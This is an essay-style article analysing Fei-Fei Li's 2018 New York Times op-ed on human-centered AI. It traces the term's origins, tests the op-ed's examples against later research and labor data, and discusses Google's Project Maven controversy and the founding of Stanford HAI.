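# Fei-Fei Li's 2018 op-ed "How to Make A.I. That's Good for People"

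## What the op-ed said

*How to Make A.I. That's Good for People* (2018) is an opinion piece of about a thousand words by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The New York Times published it online on March 7, 2018, and printed it on page 27 of Section A under the headline "How to Make A.I. Human-Friendly". Li calls for "human-centered A.I." and sets three goals for it: AI should reflect more of the depth of human intelligence, it should enhance people and not replace them, and concern for its effect on humans should guide each step of its development.

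Google, where Li then worked, ran the full text on its company blog as *How to make AI that's good for people* and credited the Times in a closing line. Her request that corporations adopt ethical AI policies was therefore also among Google's own public statements.

### Li and AI in early 2018

When she wrote the op-ed, Li was a professor of computer science at Stanford and directed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab. She was also chief scientist for AI research at Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organizations. According to *It's On Us*, a Caltech interview for the university's alumni, she led Google's AI center in China as well.

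Researchers knew Li best as the creator of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs that she and her colleagues first presented in 2009. A program can learn to recognize a leopard from many photographs that people have labeled "leopard", and ImageNet had more labeled examples than earlier collections. In 2012 a neural network (a program of many simple connected units that adjusts itself to its training examples) won the yearly ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and much of the field then switched to neural networks.

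In early 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, AI's results were impressive but narrow. Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018), a book on AI and society, gives a fair picture of the field at the time. In 2015 the company's researchers announced a system that identified objects in a standard ImageNet test as accurately as people do. In 2017 they announced one that transcribed recorded speech with an error rate of 5.1 percent, matching a team of professional transcribers. Microsoft conceded that most progress had come on single tasks, such as playing a game or predicting traffic, and that no system came near a child's ability to understand the world.

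Li took the same view in an interview five months before the op-ed. In *Put Humans at the Center of AI* (Knight, 2017), she called the AI of the day "the great triumph of pattern recognition" and said that it lacked awareness of context. She repeated a 1970s quip about a machine that finds the perfect chess move while the room burns. "We need to be much more human-centered," she said.

### The argument

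Li opens the op-ed by describing how quickly AI had advanced. When she was a graduate student in the early 2000s, computers could barely find sharp edges in a photograph. More data, better algorithms and faster hardware had since brought AI from universities into manufacturing, health care, transportation and retail. Li worries that enthusiasm for AI "is preventing us from reckoning with its looming effects on ...". Despite its name, she writes, there is nothing "artificial" about the technology, because humans make it, intend it to behave like humans, and are affected by it. She argues that human concerns must therefore guide AI if it is to play a positive role.

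Humans also make harmful AI systems, and those systems affect humans too, so the premise alone cannot distinguish human-centered AI from other AI. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Guest makes a similar argument against the term itself, saying that all AI involves human cognition and is therefore human-centered. On this view, it is more useful to ask whether a system displaces human cognitive labor, which Guest considers harmful, enhances it, which is beneficial, or replaces it, which is neutral. Li can answer this because her label names an aim for developers as well as describing the machines, but then her three goals have to distinguish human-centered AI from the rest.

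She argues for the first goal with an example from vision, her own field. People take in the obvious content of a scene along with its context and nuance, whereas machine perception "remains strikingly narrow". As evidence, she cites image-captioning software in her lab, which wrote sentences describing photographs but missed things that any person would see. She argues that machines without insight into the "fuzzier" dimensions of human experience can hardly anticipate people's needs, much less contribute to their well-being. She expects the remedy to come partly from outside computer science and wants programmers to work with people in cognitive science, psychology and sociology.

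This leads to the second goal, "enhancing us, not replacing us". Li expects that technology built on a richer understanding of people will "collaborate and communicate more naturally", and that this collaboration will make enhancement possible. She later went further in New America's *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics*, an interview about the same three principles, where she said that the science had to advance before the other two could succeed. Her example was a rescue robot, which would need to understand an injured person's pain, including where it is, and their state of mind.

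The two possibilities are usually called augmentation, in which a machine helps a person do a task better, and automation, in which a machine does a task that a person did before. Li does not use the word "augmentation" in the op-ed, and she does not reject automation. In her examples, surgery and the care of old people, software takes over some of the watching and checking so that the surgeon or caretaker can attend to the rest. She approves of automating the parts of jobs that are "repetitive, error-prone and even dangerous", which leaves people the creative, intellectual and emotional roles "for which humans are still best suited". The same device can therefore automate a task and augment a job. Whether it enhances or replaces the worker depends on how many tasks remain, and Li concedes with the word "still" that this number may fall.

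Li does not address the possibility that progress on her first goal could make the second harder to reach. A machine that understood people more deeply would be a better assistant to a nurse, but it could also do more of the nurse's work. The result would then depend on what employers want, and an early reader doubted that goodwill would decide it. Tony (2018), in *Fei-Fei Li*, a blog post that reproduced the op-ed when it appeared, called Li's argument valid but quoted Joseph Aoun, the president of Northeastern University, against it: "If technology can replace human beings on the job, it will." Aoun wrote that stopping this would require changing the basic incentives of the market economy.

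Li concedes that "no amount of ingenuity" will "fully eliminate the threat of job displacement", and she introduces her third goal to deal with the harm that good design cannot prevent. The goal is for concern about AI's effect on humans to guide development at each step. This is the broadest of her goals and the least definite. One can check whether a caption mentions the bronze, or whether a hospital kept its staff, but it is much harder to say what would count as failing to be guided by concern.

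In one sentence under the same goal, she lists three dangers besides lost jobs: machine learning systems biased against underrepresented groups, the conflict between people's right to privacy and the technology's need for data, and the geopolitical effects of "a global intelligence race". She does not explain any of them.

Li argues that universities should connect computer science with the social sciences and humanities through joint projects, courses and seminars. She wants governments to do more to encourage computer science education, especially among girls, racial minorities and other groups underrepresented in AI. She says corporations should match their investment in algorithms with "ethical A.I. policies that temper ambition with responsibility".

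The request about education came out of work Li was already doing. In 2015 she and her former student Olga Russakovsky started a two-week summer program at Stanford that introduced about two dozen high school girls to AI research, and by 2017 it had grown into a national nonprofit. Her reason, she told Knight, was that developers who do not represent all walks of life will very likely produce biased technology. At a public event six days after the op-ed, she said that AI "doesn't belong to just a few tech giants in Silicon Valley" (VentureBeat, 2018).

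Li's list does not include regulation. She asks governments to teach, and leaves companies to restrain themselves through their own policies. Not everyone in the industry took this approach at the time. In their foreword to Microsoft's book, the company's president, Brad Smith, and its head of AI research, Harry Shum, called it "unrealistic and even misguided" to think that ethical principles and best practices would be enough. They wanted the technology to mature before anyone wrote the rules, but they expected a "new generation of laws" and lawyers who specialize in AI by 2038.

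Li closes by writing that no technology reflects its creators more than AI does, and she cites a saying that machine values are human values. Three months earlier, she had similarly told GZERO Media (2017) that "our technology reflects our collective value". She concludes that however autonomous the technology becomes, its impact "will always be our responsibility". She does not say who "we" are. Her requests just before this suggest that she means universities, governments and companies, but a responsibility that everyone holds is hard to enforce against any particular person or institution.

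### The history behind the first goal

Li tries to persuade computer scientists that they need other fields by arguing that they have needed them before. She says working with outsiders would be "a return to the roots of our field, not a departure from it" and gives two examples.

One is the work of the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded single neurons in a cat's visual cortex while showing the animal patterns of light. Some cells fired only when an edge or bar appeared at a certain angle in a certain place. Others responded to the same angle anywhere in a wider area, as if they pooled the signals of many simpler cells. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a program on this plan, with early layers that pick out small features and later ones that combine them. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 is the same kind of program. The debt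 is therefore real, though Li's "more than 60 years" slightly overstates its age, since Hubel and Wiesel published their first joint paper on the cat's cortex in 1959.

Her other case is WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller and his team built at Princeton. It groups words into sets of synonyms and records how the sets relate, such as that a dog is a kind of animal. Li's team used this structure for ImageNet, taking sets of nouns from WordNet and collecting photographs for each.

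Li writes that Miller created WordNet in 1995, which is about ten years too late. History of Information's *George A. Miller Begins WordNet, a Lexical Database* puts the start in 1985. Fellbaum, a linguist who worked on the project, recalls in the obituary *George A. Miller* that he recruited colleagues, students and his wife for it in the mid-1980s. In the winter of 1990, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues described the database in *Introduction to WordNet*, the first article in a journal issue devoted to it. Li's date is probably that of a 1995 article by Miller that researchers commonly cite for WordNet.

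The slip doesn't damage her argument, but the rest of the story complicates it. Miller wanted to find out whether a network of linked meanings, then a fashionable theory of how people store words in memory, could cover most of English. Fellbaum writes that WordNet's use in language software was "in fact unintended" and surprised the team, which released the database publicly because a government sponsor required it. As WordNet spread, its makers largely gave up the claim that it modeled human memory. AI did gain something valuable from psychology, which supports Li's point about collaboration. But programmers valued WordNet as a very large, orderly catalog, whether or not it was right about the mind, so it gives weaker support to the idea that machines improve when their builders understand people better.

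### Where "human-centered AI" came from

Both the phrase "human-centered AI" and the idea predate Li's op-ed, although the technology news site Synced reported in March 2019, in *Stanford University Launches 'Human-Centered' AI Institute*, that she "coined the concept" there. Li's wording, "I call this approach", invites that reading.

The phrase "human-centered AI" was at least 19 years old when the op-ed appeared. Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2023) reviewed 109 publications in *Defining Human-Centered AI* and traced the phrase to 1999, when Oscar Garcia, a computer scientist at Wright State University, published an encyclopedia chapter on complexity "from a Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Perspective". Garcia had written about complexity a year earlier in *An eclectic approach to complexity from a human-centered perspective* (1998).

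Similar phrases were common in the industry shortly before the op-ed. Researchers held a workshop on "human-centered machine learning" at the main conference on human-computer interaction in 2016, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Google took up that name in July 2017, eight months before Li's piece, when Wattenberg and Viégas (2017), in *PAIR*, announced the company's People + AI Research group. They asked how AI could "aid and augment professionals in their work", which is close to Li's second goal. Smith and Shum (2018) announced Microsoft's book, *The Future Computed*, on January 17, seven weeks before the op-ed. The book has a section headed "Making Human-Centered AI Available to All" and states the aim as augmenting human abilities. Like Li, Smith and Shum wanted engineers to learn more about the liberal arts.

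None of this shows that Li borrowed the term. She told New America that she and her Stanford colleagues began forming their framework around 2016 and 2017, as AI started to affect everyday life. Several groups seem to have started using the same term at about the same time.

The idea behind the words is much older. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "symbiosis" in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He expected this arrangement to last a long time, but thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most things. Li sets no time limit. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart laid out a program for "augmenting human intellect" with computers. In the 1980s, when personal computers reached people with no technical training, designers developed human-centered design as a reaction against software designed around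 the machine. Xu (2021) sees this history repeating itself with AI. By 1991 NASA had guidelines for "human-centered" automation in aircraft.

Li added a particular set of goals and a readership far beyond specialists. Some of her wording caught on. In 2019, Xu proposed a definition under which AI should reflect "the depth characterized by human intelligence", which is nearly her phrase. But Schmager and colleagues found that researchers most often use a definition by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, which has a different emphasis. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman traces it to public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of MIT, who favored software agents that act on their own initiative. Shneiderman wanted people to understand and control what their software does, and later argued that a system can be highly automated and still leave its user firmly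 in control. Li asks for machines that understand people and developers who care about them, but her three goals do not include user control.

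## The op-ed's own examples, then and now

### The two captions

Li's evidence that machine perception was narrow consisted of two captions produced by software in her lab. The software described one photograph as "a man riding a horse" but failed to note that both were bronze sculptures. It summarized another as zebras grazing on a savanna beneath a rainbow, without conveying the scene's vibrancy. Li calls the first kind of gap trivial and the second more profound. But the zebra caption was accurate, so it counts as a failure only if a caption should convey beauty.

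Li does not name the program, but she and Andrej Karpathy had described one of this kind in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (2015). One neural network summarized the photograph as a list of numbers. A second network wrote the sentence one word at a time, based on those numbers and the words it had already written. The program learned from photographs that people had described in a sentence, and training rewarded it for matching their wording. Such a program tends to write the most likely sentence, and most photographs of a figure on horseback show a living rider. People paid to write short descriptions also seldom mention beauty.

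General-purpose models now accept photographs as well as text, and are trained on far more of both. They can recognize a bronze statue and write a paragraph about the light over a savanna, so the first example no longer shows a limit of the technology. The second is harder to settle, because if "aesthetic awareness" means an inner experience, no caption could demonstrate it. A model can call a rainbow beautiful because people write that about rainbows, and Li would probably not accept this as awareness. 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声：请别再说AI会“取代”我们* (2026), a Chinese transcript of an interview with her, records her view that mathematics explains what current models do and that she had seen no clear evidence of human-like awareness in any of them.

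Li's own research has moved from describing pictures to what she calls spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space. *Thinking in Space* (2024), which she wrote with Yang, Yang and other colleagues, tests this ability in AI models with more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces. A model had to watch a video and then, for example, count the chairs, estimate the size of the room or plan a route through it. People answered about 79 percent correctly on a sample of the questions. The best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45 percent. Telling models to reason step by step in words did not help, but having them first sketch a map of where objects stood improved their answers about relative distance. Later models have scored higher.

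Li still considers the problem open. Her test for solving it, in the same interview, is a machine that can work out the whole three-dimensional world behind any photograph and generate such a world from a sentence. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) calls a true understanding of the physical world "one of AI's biggest unsolved problems". Li also has a commercial interest in saying so. Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) reported that she and others were attracting money for "world models", and in September 2026 the chipmaker AMD announced it would buy her company, World Labs, for $8.2 billion in stock.

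### Cognitive science or scale

A year after Li called for help from cognitive science and related fields, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued nearly the opposite in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He claimed that general methods that can use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. Chess programs that searched deeply beat programs that encoded how grandmasters think, and the same happened in Go and speech recognition. In vision, networks that learned their own features overtook programs that relied on features chosen by researchers.

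Image captioning fits Sutton's account better than Li's. Nobody gave the newer models a theory of sculpture or of aesthetic experience. The field even relies less than it did on designs inspired by the cat's visual cortex. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) showed that a network designed for text could match the best networks modeled on the cortex if it trained on enough images. With less data it did worse, which suggests that built-in knowledge of vision is most useful when examples are scarce.

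Li's account of her career is partly consistent with this. In the interview 凤凰网 published, she credits the 2012 breakthrough to data, neural networks and Nvidia's chips arriving together. She says researchers around 2006 had missed that an algorithm needs enough examples to generalize, so that it can recognize cats it has never seen. She had expected it to take many more years to build programs that understand what is happening in a picture.

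In her story, other sciences mostly supplied goals. Neuroscientists convinced Li that recognizing objects is basic to human vision, so she set out to build a machine that could do it. Later she read the zoologist Andrew Parker, who holds that the first light-sensitive cells set off an evolutionary arms race about 540 million years ago, since animals that could see could also hunt and hide. From this she concluded that perception exists for the sake of action, and she turned to spatial intelligence. The other sciences made a real contribution by helping Li choose what to build, but it was smaller than the op-ed promised, because building it depended mostly on data and computing power.

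### Emulating people or amplifying them

Ben Shneiderman's version of human-centered AI conflicts with Li's first goal itself. *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025) summarizes his principle that AI should amplify human intelligence rather than emulate it, because AI and human intelligence differ in kind. By this standard, making a machine more like a person improves it only if people can do more with it. Shneiderman's model is the phone camera, which focuses and steadies the image while the user decides what to frame and when to shoot.

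Li still wanted AI to emulate human intelligence. Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018), which she wrote with John Etchemendy seven months after the op-ed, states that AI must incorporate more of the "versatility, nuance, and depth of the human intellect". Her op-ed had also ended with the hope that machines would be "partners in securing our well-being". Shneiderman, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, expects "supertools" and "active appliances" instead of partners. For example, a robot could carry an older person's dishes from the dinner table to an ordinary dishwasher, but he would prefer a small dishwasher beside the table, which has no understanding of its owner and lets them slide the plates in themselves.

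The example works because the owner can still lift a plate. Someone who has become confused, or cannot say where it hurts, needs a caretaker or a machine to detect the problem. Shneiderman's argument holds for tools that a capable person operates, but Li's first goal matters more for machines that monitor people who cannot operate them. Of her two examples of enhancement, surgery involves the first kind of machine and elder care the second.

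### Surgery

In Li's example of an operating room, surgeons concentrate on "traits like dexterity and adaptability" while software keeps track of mundane tasks and protects against error and fatigue. *SRT-H* (Finn and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical that did some of the dexterous work. It clipped and cut the duct and artery that surgeons must sever to remove a gallbladder, and succeeded on all eight gallbladders tested without anyone taking control.

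*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study, explains how the robot worked. People first operated it by hand on 34 samples of pig tissue, producing about 17 hours of recordings. Annotators labeled each of the procedure's 17 steps, along with corrections such as "move right arm to the right". One model then learned to choose the next step or correction, in words, from the latest images. A second model turned those words into about two seconds of movement at a time. The first model picked the right next step 97 percent of the time but the right correction only 70 percent of the time. The system could tolerate some wrong corrections because the first model processed new images every three seconds.

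In a small comparison with one expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took nearly 41 percent longer. Axel Krieger, who helped develop it, told Science Friday in *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran it slowly so they could intervene. The tissue came from dead pigs, which don't bleed or breathe. Eight successes are also few, since a system that failed 31 percent of the time would still succeed in eight operations in a row about one time in twenty.

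In the experiment, the robot did the dexterous work and adapted to each gallbladder while people loaded new clips and swapped its tools, the reverse of Li's division of labor. Krieger's stated aim is still close to hers: "Always surgeon supervision. Our goal is not to replace surgeons." He expects demand for surgery to grow as the population ages, and wants a surgeon who is tired late in the day to be able to watch the robot do part of an operation.

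A closer match to the op-ed is software that moves the camera during keyhole surgery, a job otherwise done by a human assistant. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that did this throughout complete operations on living tissue. Surgeons reported a lower workload than with a human assistant, and the view was better. In Li's terms, the system enhances the surgeon but replaces the assistant, so whether it meets her second goal depends on whose job you consider.

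Hospitals have so far adopted little of this. Surgeons use robots in nearly a quarter of American operations, but they control the instruments themselves, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* classes most commercial systems as having no autonomy. Surgeons also controlled the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs in 2026, according to Cockerill (2026), in *World First*. For now, surgeons ordinarily remain in charge, as Li pictured, largely because autonomous systems are still in the laboratory.

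### Care of older people

Li doubted that robots would ever be ideal custodians of the elderly. She hoped instead that sensors would check drug doses and safety lists, letting caretakers "focus more on their relationships" with the people in their care. She continued to promote the idea in her slides *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Biden White House archived. The slides show sensors logging when staff start a respirator or set up a drip, and propose similar monitoring for old people who live at home.

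Such sensors could be especially useful for detecting delirium, a sudden state of confusion common among older hospital patients. It comes and goes during the day, so a nurse who checks at fixed times can miss it. In *Video-based detection of Delirium in hospitalized adults*, Mendu, Tesh and colleagues (2026) assessed 50 patients for delirium every day and recorded short videos of them. A machine learning model analyzed the patients' eye movements, facial expressions and posture. The researchers found that these features could identify delirium without adding work for the staff, but they call the result a proof of concept that needs testing on patients elsewhere. In November 2026 Stanford HAI announced a system that monitors intensive-care patients around the clock for subtle signs of delirium.

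Researchers hope to use similar methods outside hospitals. Dementia can develop for years before a person gets lost or has a bad fall. In *Could computer vision help spot dementia early?*, Weiler (2026) interviewed the Stanford psychiatry professor Ehsan Adeli about using video and voice assistants to detect it sooner. These systems support Li's first goal better than the captions do, since they are useful only if they can read a person's face and movements.

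AI fall alerts are already in routine use. *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (Health Data Management, 2026) reported that the hospital system extended them after a pilot recorded fewer falls. An alert helps only if someone reaches the bed in time, and it can pull a nurse away from another patient. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, illustrates this with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. A remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her care of one patient to send her to another who might fall. She spends much of her shift at a screen, correcting AI-drafted charts and orders. Her day shows how monitoring can take up the time that Li expected it to free, although a composite cannot show how common such days are.

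### Who gets the saved hour

When a device does save time, someone has to decide how to use that time. Joseph Aoun objected that employers will choose to replace workers. Tony quoted this objection against Li and added that nobody could monitor such decisions across an international market.

In a hypothetical ward, ten nurses each work an eight-hour shift, 80 hours in all, and new sensors save each nurse one hour. The hospital can keep all ten nurses and give patients ten more hours of attention. It can also schedule nine nurses, who supply 72 hours for the remaining 70 hours of work, and give patients the extra two hours. In either case the sensors enhance the work of every nurse still on the ward, but their design doesn't determine which option the hospital chooses. According to Wells and Park, software also plays a part in that decision, because an AI scheduling system sets how many nurses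 work each shift.

Aoun's objection does not hold in every case. A hospital with more patients than its staff can treat gains by using the saved hours for treatment, as in Krieger's forecast of rising demand for surgery.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen examined it in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. They compared occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI can do. The November 2025 version found that, after adjusting for firm-wide shocks, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where they mostly use it for help.

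This supports Li's view that the difference between augmentation and automation matters, and Aoun's that employers will automate when they can. It does not prove that AI caused the decline, because technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found no clear disruption in the American labor market as a whole. The two results are compatible if the effect is real but still confined to young workers in a few occupations.

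Workers may also keep their jobs but have less control over how AI is used in their work. San Martín cites a survey of 50 translators in the United States, who expected this to happen to them. They blamed the agencies and clients who impose the tools, not the technology.

### Enhancement, replacement and displacement

Li's second goal also assumes that a person with a machine does better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better, probably because people overruled it at the wrong moments. Combinations did relatively well at creating content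 and badly at making decisions. The experiments predate the models of 2025 and 2026, and as AI improves, a human partner will lower the score on more tasks.

"Enhancing" and "replacing" are also too few categories. Guest uses three, based on what happens to a person's own skill. Enhancement adds to it, as when people who learn the abacus get better at mental arithmetic. Replacement leaves it roughly as it was. The alarm clock replaced the "knocker-upper", who was paid to wake dockers, but the sleeper lost no ability. Displacement erodes skill or keeps it from forming, as a calculator does for a child who has not yet learned to add, though it does an adult no harm.

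Guest's scheme treats the replacement of the knocker-upper as "neutral", although the occupation disappeared. The scheme is about effects on skills, so Li's worry about lost jobs needs separate treatment. Its categories are also hard to apply. Guest calls an adult's calculator neutral replacement in one place and probable enhancement in another. Guest also classes chatbots and image generators as displacement in every case, although the calculator example implies that a tool's category depends on who uses it.

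Even so, the distinction reveals a risk that Li's wording misses, because people can keep their jobs while losing the skills behind them. Krieger's safeguard is that the surgeon can always take over from the robot. Guest quotes an older warning that cosmonauts who only monitor automatic equipment lose the skills they need when it fails. A surgeon who has mostly watched a robot place clips may also lack the skills to take over. The payroll data point to a similar problem, because young workers who aren't hired don't gain experience.

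### The roles Li left to people

Li thought humans were "still best suited" to creative, intellectual and emotional roles. Mathematics is a demanding test of the first two, and by late 2026 AI's achievements there contradicted her view. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. Some of this work was creative by ordinary standards. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, saw a completely new construction in OpenAI's proof of it.

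People still choose many of the problems and direct the systems, but AI now does a large part of the intellectual work that Li said still belonged to people. The changes have also come in a different order than she foresaw. AI proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while surgeons still move nearly every robotic instrument by hand. Emotional roles may have changed less. In Wells and Park's story, an old man throws a shoe at a screen where an "AI nurse" is explaining his discharge, because he wants to talk to a human.

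Li has kept to her second goal. According to the host of Lenny's Newsletter, a technology podcast, she believes that AI will not replace humans but will require them to take responsibility for themselves. In an interview that 凤凰网 published in October 2026, she said that hearing the word "replace" applied to AI made her uncomfortable, and that the public should drop it and think of AI as enhancing people. She added that this was at least what she hoped AI would be. Her view is consistent with the op-ed as an aim for developers, but it is an incomplete description of AI in 2026. Without the word "replace", the public would find it harder to discuss the young workers in the payroll data or the tenth nurse on the ward.

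## How Google, Stanford and researchers responded

### Project Maven

When Li asked corporations to adopt ethical AI policies, her employer, Google, held a military AI contract that it had not made public. The contract was part of Project Maven, a US Defense Department program begun in 2017 that uses AI to identify objects in drone footage. The technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's involvement on March 6, 2018, and the Times published Li's op-ed online the next day. The op-ed does not mention military uses of AI.

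Google had won the work by September 2017. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) draws on an email thread from that month, in which Aileen Black of Google's defense sales team told colleagues the deal was worth $25 to $30 million in total, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She expected the budget to grow to $250 million a year. Google's role stayed hidden because another firm, ECS Federal, held the contract with the Pentagon. After the news broke, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million.

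Li joined the thread to discuss publicity. According to Business Insider, she told the head of defense sales, Scott Frohman, to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". She wrote that weaponized AI was probably the most sensitive topic in the field and "red meat to the media". She reminded her colleagues that Google Cloud had spent 2017 promoting "Democratizing AI", and that she and Greene were discussing "Humanistic AI" for business customers. She urged them to protect "these very positive images". Black expected the news to get out anyway and suggested that Google release it on its own terms, but the company never announced the contract.

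About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter, and about a dozen resigned. At the end of May, the Times and The Intercept published parts of the emails. Li replied in a statement to the Times that she believed in "human-centered AI" that benefits people, and that it was "deeply against my principles" to work on any project she thought would weaponize AI.

The emails make the op-ed look partly like image protection. In them, Li described humane AI as a theme for selling cloud services and advised her colleagues to hide the AI in a contract that threatened that theme. Six months later she published the op-ed, which called for humane AI using a similar term, and Google reprinted it. In the passages The Intercept published, Li and her colleagues discuss revenue and reputation but not the people the drones filmed.

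There is also good evidence that Li meant what she wrote. She began planning an institute on the same idea in 2016, before she joined Google, and was arguing for human-centered AI in interviews by the fall of 2017. The thread was about a press plan, so it is weak evidence of what else she thought about the contract. Her statement is also consistent with supporting the contract, if she did not regard Maven as a weapon.

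Whether Google's work was a weapons project depends on how much of the path to an airstrike counts. Google called the work non-offensive because the software flagged images for a person to review. An internal timeline lists its first aims as detecting, classifying and, to a limited degree, tracking objects. The engineers were also considering "more challenging use-cases" that the military had raised. They visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would test the product. Fortune (2026) describes the footage analysis as part of "targeting workflows", and critics in 2018 warned that it could make drone strikes more accurate.

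The dates alone do not show that Li wrote the op-ed in response to the news. Newspapers usually accept and edit opinion pieces some time before printing them, and one day would have been very short notice. But Google already knew about its own contract, and Black had warned in September that it would become public, so Li could have had Maven in mind whenever she wrote. None of the published emails mentions an op-ed.

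Whichever reading is right, the episode shows a gap in the third goal. Li asks developers to let concern for people guide each step of their work, but she does not ask them to tell the public what they are building. Her advice to keep quiet therefore broke no rule in the op-ed. But if everyone is responsible for the impact of AI, as she concludes, people need to know about a project before they can act on that responsibility.

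### Google's weapons pledge

Google told its staff at the start of June 2018 that it would not renew the Maven contract, and published AI principles a few days later. The principles ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, but allowed other military work. This was the kind of policy Li had asked corporations to adopt in March. The employee protest is a more likely cause than the op-ed, since Google had known about the contract for months and acted only after the protest and the press coverage that followed.

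Within a year, doubts arose about how far the policy reached. The Intercept (2019) reported on startups backed by Gradient Ventures, Google's fund for AI companies. One supplied the US Army with software for analyzing battlefield drone data, and an Arizona sheriff's department with software for spotting people crossing the Mexican border. Another helped police fly fleets of surveillance drones over American cities. Anonymous Google employees said this work appeared to sidestep Google's commitment to vet and disclose military and law enforcement uses of its technology. Google had not promised that every company it invested in would follow its principles, but it could still profit from their work.

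In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change in a blog post, writing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. By early May 2026 Google had agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as OpenAI and xAI had already done. Close to 600 employees had signed an open letter against the deal by the time news of it leaked. Fortune reported that this time the leadership did not give in.

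Under "any lawful purpose," the law sets the limit instead of Google's own policy. For almost seven years Google had a policy that excluded a profitable line of business, but the company could delete it without anyone's consent. Employees were the main check on Google in 2018. Eight years later far fewer of them signed, and they no longer had a written promise to hold the company to.

### From op-ed to institute

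Li's request to universities had a more lasting result, largely because she carried it out herself. In the summer of 2016, she told John Etchemendy, a philosopher who was then Stanford's provost, that the people building AI came from too few backgrounds, as the two recount in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019). Most had studied mathematics, computer science or engineering, and very few were women or members of underrepresented groups. Li wanted to bring the humanities into technology, the reverse of what Etchemendy had worked on.

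She kept working on the plan during a sabbatical at Google, which lasted from January 2017 to September 2018 according to Stanford HAI's profile of her. In 2017 she discussed it with Stanford's new president and recruited two computer scientists, James Landay and Chris Manning. Etchemendy agreed to lead the project with her. The op-ed therefore gave the public an early statement of the idea behind the institute, but planning had already begun. Li was also developing "Humanistic AI" as a theme for Google's customers in the same year that she was developing human-centered AI as a research program at Stanford.

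Stanford announced the initiative on October 18, 2018, and based it on "three simple but powerful ideas". These are recognizably the op-ed's goals in different words.

| The op-ed, March 2018 | HAI's announcement, October 2018 | HAI's launch, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should reflect more of the depth of human intelligence | AI must incorporate more of the versatility, nuance and depth of the human intellect | Developers must create intelligence as subtle and nuanced as that of humans |
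| AI should enhance people and not replace them | AI's ultimate purpose should be to enhance "our humanity", not diminish or replace it | AI applications should augment human capabilities and not replace humans |
| Concern for AI's effect on humans should guide each step of development | Developers should pair their work with ongoing study of its impact on society, and be guided by it | Researchers must study and forecast AI's human impact, and guide development accordingly |

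The third goal changed most. The op-ed asks only that developers be concerned about people, while the institute asks for study and later for forecasts, which outsiders can read and compare with events. The second goal became vaguer in October, since enhancing "our humanity" could mean many things, and then more definite at the launch, when the institute adopted the word "augment". In March 2019 the institute also moved human impact to first place and intelligence to last. The launch text capitalizes "Human", "Augment" and "Intelligence", so the new order may reflect the institute's initials more than its priorities.

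By its launch on March 18, 2019, the institute had funded roughly 50 research projects, including ways to detect gender and ethnic bias in algorithms, a system for assigning refugees to places where they would settle well, and studies of how AI affects doctors' decisions. Campus Technology's *New Stanford Institute Focuses on Human Benefits of AI* reported that 200 faculty members were taking part and that the institute planned to hire 20 more for interdisciplinary work. Its founding team included an economist, a political scientist and a bioengineer. This is close to what the op-ed had asked of universities.

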